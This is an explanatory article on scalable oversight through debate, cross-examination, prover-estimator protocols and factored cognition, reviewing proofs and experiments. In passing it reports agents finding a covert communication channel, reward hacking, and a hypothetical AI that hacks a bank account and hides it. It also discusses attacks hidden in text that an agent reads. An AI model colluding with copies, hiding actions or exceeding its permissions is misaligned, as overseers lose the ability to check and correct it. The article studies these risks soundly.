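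If an argument had only one ambiguous word, Bob could ask Alice what she means before he chooses. Questioning copies separately is meant for arguments with more ambiguity than a judge has time to clear up. In one of the team's puzzles, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the debaters argue about what happens to the water level when it melts. Barnes and colleagues found that "the displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air, to a volume or a weight, and to displaced water or displaced air. The judge doesn't watch the cross-examination, so it takes up her time only when a debater quotes from it. A debater can ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to quote.

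Human debaters can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes for questioning a saved copy. A debater surprised by an answer could return to the point in the debate where the term in question first appeared and replay the debate from there with the meaning settled. In another version, which the team had not tested, a teammate who had left the room would read the debate only up to that point and then answer the question.

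### Suspects in separate rooms

Police question suspects separately for much the same reason. Two suspects can agree on a story before their arrest, but if they can't talk during questioning, any detail they forgot to settle may give them away. Complexity theorists study a similar situation in interactive proofs, where a verifier with little computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying.

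Suppose a prover claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The map shows Luxembourg, Belgium, France and Germany, which all border one another, so the claim is false. The verifier has time for only two questions per test, as she would on an enormous map. If she asks one prover about two neighbours, he can always name two different colours.

With two provers in separate rooms, she can ask each one about a single country. She picks one of ten tests at random. In six of them she asks each prover about a different side of a border, and in the other four she asks both about the same country. If the provers use the same colouring, they will fail at least one border test, and if they use different colourings, they will fail at least one same-country test. So they have at least a one in ten chance of failing each time, and at most about a 0.5% chance of passing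 50 tests.

The provers may agree on anything beforehand, but this doesn't help them because there is no valid colouring to agree on. If the first could whisper, "She asked me about France and I said red," the second could always give a matching answer. Copies of one model are like provers who have planned everything together, so the method still works when they share weights, but not if they can communicate during the questioning.

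A verifier who questions a single prover can check any claim in PSPACE, the class of problems that Irving and colleagues showed a debate between perfect players can settle. With two provers who can't communicate, the verifier can check any claim in NEXP. This class contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that is easy to check step by step but may be exponentially long. For example, a question of 100 symbols could need a proof of 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. NEXP includes all of PSPACE and is probably much larger.

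If a map has 10^30 countries and only one faulty border, random tests would almost never find it. Theorists solved this by having the provers encode the colouring so that one error affects a large part of the code. Debate instead relies on the opponent, who is supposed to know where the error is.

Barnes and colleagues argue that cross-examination lets debate reach NEXP as well. Suppose Alice misstates the result of a computation with 2^100 steps, and each intermediate state is too large for the judge to read. Alice can describe the states at the beginning, middle and end only vaguely. Many exact states fit each description, so Bob can't tell which half contains the mistake, just as he couldn't pin down "output". Under cross-examination, he can ask a copy of Alice from before the debate about any single bit of any state. The copy doesn't know which part is in dispute, so its most common answers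 together describe one fixed history of the computation. This history ends in a false result, so it must contain a false step. Bob can find that step in 100 halvings, and the judge has to check only the few bits involved. If Alice changes one of those bits to defend her claim, Bob can show the judge that her copies answered differently.

### How far this applies to trained models

Developers can easily copy a debater by saving the model along with everything it has read and restarting it later. Guaranteeing that the copies can't communicate is harder. During the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's agents found a channel for communicating.

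A question can also give away information. If Bob asks about "output" only after he has challenged the first claim, his wording may reveal which claim is in dispute, and the copy can then pick the meaning that best defends that claim. He would do better to mix such questions with others or ask them before choosing which claim to challenge.

The argument for NEXP assumes that Bob can predict how Alice's copies will usually answer. Identical weights don't ensure this, because each debater may have focused on its own side of the question. Developers might improve Bob's predictions by letting both debaters draw on the same internal computation.

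Random variation is a problem for honest debaters too. Suppose an honest model misreads a question 5% of the time. If a dishonest opponent asks ten copies that question, there is a 40% chance of at least one bad answer, and the opponent can quote that answer and omit the rest. The judge would need to know what the copies usually answer.

Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might never settle on a strategy. A debater benefits from being predictable to its own copies and unpredictable to its opponent, but the opponent is a copy too. They compared this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players are identical, and teammates lose unless they make the same move, but they can't agree on one in secret. The researchers thought such a game has no equilibrium for training to reach.

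The assumption that caused the most trouble, however, was that debaters have unlimited computing power.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes ran into the difficulty while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that, without friction, both had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

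Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call such cases obfuscated arguments. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method can factor it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and says that there is no factor below X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring the number. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose in the same way. With even odds each time, his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

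Questioning Alice's copies separately doesn't help Bob here. They can all give the same answer, that a given range contains no factor, and for any small range this is almost certainly true. Cross-examination forces a debater to answer consistently, but someone still has to find the false answer. Alice doesn't know which one it is either, so her copies can't reveal it.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because Bob might convince the judge that checking the primality test is much easier than searching for factors. They were more worried about arguments that look just like honest ones, which they thought they could construct for every physics question they had been studying. To defend an answer, a debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues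 that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each step in the same way.

In formal logic, Alice can argue for a false statement F by using a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and that neither debater can settle. She claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She can split each claim again using another uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, only one of them false, and neither debater has any idea which. An honest argument of the same size might consist of 1,024 true statements. A judge who checks a few statements will almost certainly find no mistake in either argument.

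Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the physics arguments, according to a reply to a reader's question. The evidence comes mainly from the team's own debates, and other experts might have found more of the flaws.

Another reader suggested making both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate begins. This works if the arguments are short enough. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an argument an AI system can check in a few steps may be far too long to write down when broken into steps simple enough for a person to judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only claims in MA, a class far short of NEXP that contains roughly the claims with a proof short enough to write out and check.

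The same difficulty arises in amplification when a parent splits a question into subqueries that the model can't answer. An overseer may have to go through the whole tree to tell whether the split was good.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each part is true rather than find the false part. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

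| Step | Who does it | What they work from |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question yes or no | Alice | The question |
| Estimate the chance that the answer is yes | Bob | The question |
| Call Bob's estimate for the current claim too low, too high or about right, then split the claim | Alice | The question, the claim and Bob's estimate |
| Give probabilities for the subclaims | Bob | The question and the subclaims |
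| Choose the subclaim to pursue | Alice | Bob's probabilities |
| Supply the last piece of evidence | Alice, without the debate in view | The question and a pointer to the piece needed |
| Judge that piece | A person | The piece of evidence |

Alice keeps splitting the claim and Bob keeps making estimates until the claim is small enough for a person to judge. The restriction in the second-to-last step serves the same purpose as cross-examination. If Alice remembered the debate, she could invent a different meter reading for every claim she might have to defend. Without that context, the evidence she would give has to be consistent across all possible paths.

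Alice earns rewards by betting against Bob. In each round, a program randomly marks each subclaim true or false according to Bob's probabilities, then works out what the results imply for the claim the subclaims are meant to support. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces the draw. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches one drawn at random from Bob's first estimate.

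In the earlier example of the water company with a million meters, suppose the total is wrong because of one meter, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob has to guess at each level which part contains the error, and he almost always loses. Now he can say that the total is certainly wrong and that each of the ten regional figures has a 90% chance of being right. Whichever region Alice picks, he gives each of its districts 99%, and so on down to 99.9999% for a single meter. These estimates accurately reflect what he knows, so her bets earn nothing on average. She also doesn't get the initial reward, because Bob's first estimate contradicts her answer.

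### What stability requires

The weakness shows up if the total is right and Bob is the one lying, because he can give the same numbers. His first estimate is wrong by 100 percentage points, but his estimates for the regions are wrong by only 10, those for the districts by 1, and his last estimate by 0.0001. An honest Alice gains almost nothing by pointing this out, because the protocol can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one and rejects both.

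The stability assumption excludes arguments like this. Suppose each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are arranged in the most damaging way. The water total depends on all ten regional figures, so ρ is 10. If each figure has a 10% chance of being wrong, the total can be certain to be wrong.

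Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. Bob can't support a big lie about the majority with only tiny lies about the studies, because at least one of his estimates has to be wrong by 25 points or more.

Their main theorem has two parts, which apply to yes-or-no questions where either answer would have a checkable proof. First, if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds of splitting, whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with only moderately more computation than she has who keeps her average reward below that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly,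 plus a small margin. Alice therefore gains nothing on average by giving false answers, even when her argument is unstable, although instability does make the protocol reject some true answers.

With ρ = 4 and six rounds, Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/16,384, while a single bet in the last round can yield a reward of up to 1. The researchers estimate that training would need on the order of ρ^d debates, about 4,000 here, to get a useful signal. If each claim has 12 subclaims and Bob picks among them at random, as in the older kind of debate, training would need about three million.

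The proof is weaker evidence that anyone can train such a Bob. The upper bound on his computation includes a factor of q × 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 800 billion when q is 12. A trained model might need far less, but the procedure that constructs Bob in the proof uses the correct answers, so nobody could run it on questions that people can't answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead suggest training Bob by updating him several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.

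The first version of the theorem also defined stability incorrectly, using each subclaim's probability given the others when it should have used each subclaim's overall probability. Three of the researchers found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the new proof.

Even if the proof is correct, the protocol leaves part of the original problem unsolved. A judge can stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is harder to also accept honest arguments that depend on many steps all being right. The protocol still rejects those unless Alice can find a stable argument for the same conclusion, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know how often she can. They suggest leaving mathematical steps to software that checks formal proofs and using debate for claims supported by many uncertain pieces of evidence. They also list systematic errors in human judgement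 and information hidden in subclaims as problems for later protocols.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reported that a simpler form of debate training reduced reward hacking, but early results for the prover-estimator version are less encouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models under the prover-estimator protocol, on long-text questions with checkable answers. They describe this as the first test of the whole procedure. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

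## What is lost when no agent sees the whole

Amplification and debate both depend on splitting a hard question into pieces small enough for a limited agent or judge. Some human skills are hard to split this way because people can apply them only to a whole input and can't explain how they do it.

### A translator who never reads the sentence

Suppose the pump's manual warns in French, "Elle ne doit jamais tourner à vide." A translator who knows pumps would write "It must never run dry." If one agent sees only *tourner* and another only *à vide*, they may return "turn" and "at empty", and their parent agent may write "It must never turn at empty."

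Wei Dai proposed translation as an example of a skill that can't be divided among agents. A translator who has read thousands of sentences alongside their translations has learned to predict one from the other, but can use that knowledge only by translating. She can't write it down as rules for other agents because she doesn't know the rules.

Agents can recover some of what is lost by asking each other questions. An agent that sees only one French sentence can't tell whether *elle* refers to the pump or the turbine, since both words are feminine, but it can ask another agent to check the previous sentence. Questions like this can't recover a feel for how a whole sentence should read.

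Christiano's answer was to keep splitting tasks and accept that amplification loses some abilities. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary.

### A small core and outside help

Christiano hopes that a small core of simple questions is universal, meaning that enough copies of an overseer who can answer only those questions could together become arbitrarily smart. He argued that if people are universal at all, some universal set of questions must exist, because the set could include every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. It is much less clear that a small set would be enough.

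A universal group can still lack knowledge. If it knew no French, it would have to learn the language from grammar books, translated texts and human translators, and store what it learned. Christiano thought these stored notes could be as rich as whatever a trained network learns. But a translator who reads whole sentences for the group also reads any attack they contain. He accepted that the group would have to weigh that risk against the benefit each time, and claimed only that this might separate the problem of attacks from that of training the agent.

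In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai argued that the same loss would affect corrigibility. To help someone while leaving them in control, a helper learns about them, works out what they probably mean, and balances the request against their values. Much of this relies on judgement that the helper can't explain, just as translation does. An overseer trained on small pieces would take requests too literally, often without noticing that they were ambiguous.

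Dai didn't think outside experts would solve this. If the system learns from them in large chunks, it may corrupt them and then learn from the corrupted experts, but if it learns in small chunks, it misses the same knowledge as before. He also asked what the amplified agents would add if they could do little besides carry out literal instructions, since an ordinary machine learning system could learn from the experts directly.

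Dai gave the example of an AI that he asks to make some money and that hacks into his bank because it doesn't know he would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected to be corrected. He thought a competent agent could probably avoid the mistake, and that a single such mistake wouldn't stop people from correcting the system. So he needs much less from the small pieces than Dai does. They have to preserve an agent's willingness to be corrected, but most of its understanding of people can come later. This only works if the agent understands enough to recognise a correction.

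### Who works out how to reason

Saunders warned that if agents can't use skills that nobody can explain, people have to work out explicit ways of reasoning before the AI can learn them. People would need to know in advance which ways of splitting a task are corrigible, and even how to approach unsettled philosophical questions.

When reasoning is explicit, its errors also have to be found and corrected explicitly. Dai asked what happens when a customer sends back a bad translation. A neural network can adjust all its weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In a tree of agents, separate large branches may have estimated the likelihood of two readings of the sentence. If the system chose the wrong one, someone has to find which of thousands of small answers was at fault. A programmer would look for odd intermediate results, but recognizing them takes the feel for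 language that was lost when the task was split up.

Saunders suggested starting from the correct translation and working backwards. At each agent, the system would ask how the answers it received should have differed, then repeat the process for the agents that gave those answers. This visits each agent once, so it takes about as long as producing the translation did. Dai objected that several different changes could often explain the same error. Saunders replied that the system could change all the inputs a little and repeat, as in neural network training. Christiano expected instead to add the failure to a store of past experience, which the system would consult when making later decisions.

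### Aligned or state of the art

A competitor could copy amplification but let its agents read whole sentences, and its translations would be better. Developers will be tempted to use whichever system performs best. Dai concluded that amplification could be aligned if it split tasks finely enough, or perform at the state of the art if it didn't, but not both.

Christiano replied that for each powerful AI technique, he wanted an aligned counterpart that would work nearly as well, and that he wasn't trying to match every source of skill. He was then working on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Copying human experts raises a separate problem because the experts might be corrupted, which can happen whether an AI learns from them or merely consults them. Dai asked whether it was "cheating" to leave out techniques that competitors would be free to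 use. Christiano granted that his definition of alignment arguably covered this case, but he didn't think the problem was particularly important.

Dai then gave the example of a reinforcement learning system that might eventually match people on problems that need creative insight, through trial and error and without copying anyone. People can't say where their insights come from, so they can't divide the work of having one into parts. Christiano answered that if trial and error can produce this ability, amplification starting from a small core can produce it too.

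Saunders illustrated how this works with a search for a string of zeros and ones that meets some condition. Suppose the agents first try all 32 strings of five digits. A model trained on the results learns which beginnings rarely lead to a solution. In the next round, the agents use it to skip most of the 1,024 strings of ten digits, and a new model learns from that search. The models pick up these shortcuts during distillation, so no one has to explain them. Christiano accepted that the hard part was doing such a search without introducing harmful aims.

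Dai also described a task whose parts might be harder to learn than the whole. A network can learn to predict a property of a molecule from measurements, but a tree of agents that tried to derive the same property from quantum mechanics would have to learn every step of the simulation. Christiano said the tree needn't simulate anything and should find whatever structure the network relies on. If no one can see any such structure, he said, designers need a separate argument that the network's unexplained rule is safe to use.

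Christiano's narrower goal makes sense as a research target, but it doesn't address Dai's point about competition. Human expertise has also become harder to set aside. Today's language models get much of their knowledge from training to predict text that people wrote, and they translate well because they process whole passages. A scheme that gave up such skills would lose much of what makes the models useful.

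### One day to learn algebra

Yudkowsky's doubts about decomposition concerned ideas that take a long time to understand more than skills like translation. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he recalled Christiano describing the tree as people who each live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of others, with none of them having the overall picture. They live only a day because the trainers couldn't collect enough examples if each one took a month.

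Yudkowsky imagined an agent that starts the day knowing arithmetic, learns algebra by the evening and then stops. He asked how a group of such agents would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. An agent can explain a second derivative to a beginner by comparing it to acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no comparison that would explain the whole method well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. Notes from earlier agents don't obviously help, since a reader who needs all day to understand them has no time left to add anything. He wasn't sure that people of slightly below average intelligence, each with only one day, would ever invent the wheel.

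Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real, but he believed that even people with very little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He saw the disagreement as being about how far thinking can be divided. He proposed finding simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results and running an experiment. Inventing optimisation methods was far beyond the machine learning of the time, so the first tests of this kind used people.

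### Programmers in a relay

In its *Factored Cognition* project, Ought asked whether people who don't know the big picture can solve hard problems through small contributions that need little context. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, said the early trials were more for improving the set-up than for collecting results. The participants already knew the research.

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems in a relay. Each had ten minutes with the problem, the shared notes and the code before someone new took over. One of the organisers' own players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone. The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

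These players could read all the notes, but some needed the full ten minutes to do it. One participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the whole problem. The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of a single faulty line of code that no player found in their ten minutes.

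The organisers didn't conclude that splitting the work fails. The players were inexperienced, most took only a few turns, and there was no controlled comparison with people working alone. The relay mainly showed how inefficient short turns are when every newcomer has to catch up on the work so far. In 2019 Ought switched to software in which each person saw only one part of a tree, and its focus moved from generating answers to evaluating the work of experts.

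### Judging an argument one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested limited context more directly. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it whose chance of being true was either 90% or more, or 10% or less. The expert then built an argument for it from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument.

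The judges never saw the review. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and the system accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covers 49 reviews and 2,722 judgements.

In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the system accepted.

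| What each judge saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The main claim with quotations for and against it | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results. Judges who saw only the main claim were guessing, yet the best rule still gave them 55%, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. For arguments with subclaims, two other reasonable rules gave 59% and 55%. The 91% means that ten of the eleven accepted claims were true. The results also don't show whether adding subclaims helped.

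Ought then examined the mistakes under one of the less favourable rules, which accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. Some of these mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Other parts of the review made this clear, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but no 200-character quotation conveyed it. Ought listed ambiguous or figurative evidence as a cause of three of the nine false acceptances.

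Missing context also made true claims hard to support. One review described a series of small humiliations in the main character's life. The whole passage made clear that the reviewer liked the film, but no single sentence did. Ought listed indirect or ambiguous evidence as a cause for six of the twelve rejected claims.

In eight of the nine wrongly accepted arguments, however, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing from the step in front of them. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world, but the subclaims showed only that he was glad the film had spread. A judge could have noticed this gap without seeing more of the review. The opposing expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the twelve wrong rejections. The causes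 overlap, so these counts don't show what share of the errors each one caused.

The experiment also lacked a group of ordinary judges who read the whole review. Judges disagreed widely even about single steps, and some would probably have disagreed after reading everything. So the results can't show how much the restriction reduced accuracy.

Ought wanted to continue with deeper arguments and, eventually, claims about whole collections of books. It later built Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. Evans, one of the researchers, announced the 2020 results. Wei Dai later commented under the announcement that the results were inconclusive, and asked why the updates had ended and what this implied for the approach. When someone else asked whether anyone was still studying factored cognition, Ought answered that it wasn't sure of any work outside Elicit. Neither exchange suggests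 that an experiment had settled the matter.

In a later discussion, an engineer doubted that small teams scale up as amplification needs. On his projects, the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes disappeared once someone realised that the customer needed something else. Ten people could design a complex device because they constantly explained things to each other, but he expected a hundred people with a tenth of the time each to fail. A more optimistic participant had correctly predicted that the relay would struggle, but he pointed out that copies of one model share the same goal. He added that designers have to perfect a way of working together only once, whereas a company has to teach it to every new employee. Both could be right, since a good working method helps agents pass on what they know, but they still can't tell which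 facts another agent will turn out to need.

### Teams of language models

Researchers can now run such tests with models instead of volunteers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations, giving all of them the same tools and token budgets. The effect of teamwork depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Change compared with a single agent |
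|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a coordinating agent | 80.9% better |
| Web research, with a coordinating agent | 0.2% better |
| Web research, with agents that talk to each other directly | 9.2% better |
| Planning in which each step depends on the last, all kinds of team | 39% to 70% worse |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can study revenue while another studies costs. Teams of agents helped less once a single agent could already solve about 45% of the tasks. Agents that worked entirely separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under a coordinator that could check their work.

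The losses in planning don't prove that the agents lacked context, because the token budgets were equal and every token a team used on messages was one it couldn't use on the plan. The need to do steps in order doesn't explain the losses by itself either. The Towers of Hanoi run by Meyerson and colleagues had over a million moves that each depended on the one before, and it succeeded because the position of the disks contained all the information each agent needed.

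*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) sorted failures in several popular multi-agent systems into 14 types. A few are cases of missing context, such as an agent losing the conversation history or not passing on something it knows. Many others are failures of organisation or checking, such as repeating finished steps, not knowing when to stop, or approving work without testing it. Withheld information was among the rarest types and repeated steps among the most common. But these systems let agents share information fairly freely, so missing context would matter more in a scheme that forbids sharing.

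Researchers can separate the two kinds of loss by restoring one ingredient at a time. The bug-fixing agent that Hu and colleagues tested fixed nothing when it received nothing from the bug reports, but with short hints it did about as well as an agent that read the full reports. Its loss therefore came from missing information, and surprisingly little of it. By contrast, GPT-5.2's loss in mathematics under the recursive scheme came mostly from splitting the problems badly. Advice on how to split them more than made up for the loss, even though it contained nothing about the particular problem the model was solving.

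Neither result covers Dai's translator, because hints that supply facts and advice that improves how a task is split both have to be put into words.

### Sharing more where less can go wrong

One participant in the discussion of Dai's post suspected that overseers with plenty of information could be competent but might turn against their users, while overseers with very little could be safe but not competent enough. He wasn't sure that any amount in between would make them both safe and competent enough. However, a designer can give different agents different amounts of information.

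Suppose a translator agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of passages when it works from fragments and in 2% when it reads them whole. Suppose also that one passage in 10,000 contains an attack that works only if the translator reads all of it. If a mistake in a warranty leaflet costs $10 and a successful attack costs $1,000, showing the translator whole passages saves an average of 80 cents a passage in mistakes and adds 10 cents in expected losses from attacks. If the translator can also approve payments, so that an attack costs $100,000, the expected loss from attacks rises to $10 a passage. The designer should then show it only fragments or, better, remove its access to payments.

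The weak point of this calculation is the one in 10,000 figure, because an attacker who learns which passages the system treats as harmless will put the attack there. The translator's reply needs a limit too, because a faithful translation of a manipulative brochure is just as manipulative in English. The reply could stay behind a pointer, so that other agents query it in small pieces and only the translator reads the whole text.

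Agents can also start with very little context and request more. Ought proposed a command for looking back over the tree of questions, which would let an agent find out what *elle* refers to without receiving the whole manual. The requests give designers a record of which tasks need more context, and designers can refuse them. But an agent asks only if it notices that something is missing, and Ought's judges often failed to notice.

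Saunders thought overseers who read freely could be useful as a stopgap, if developers used them only for limited tasks and for a limited time. A designer could also let one agent read an entire brochure but do nothing except raise a warning. This would restore some of the ability to notice that a text is malicious as a whole, which agents lose when each sees only a fragment. An attack on that reader couldn't make it order a pump, but could suppress a real warning or cause a false one.
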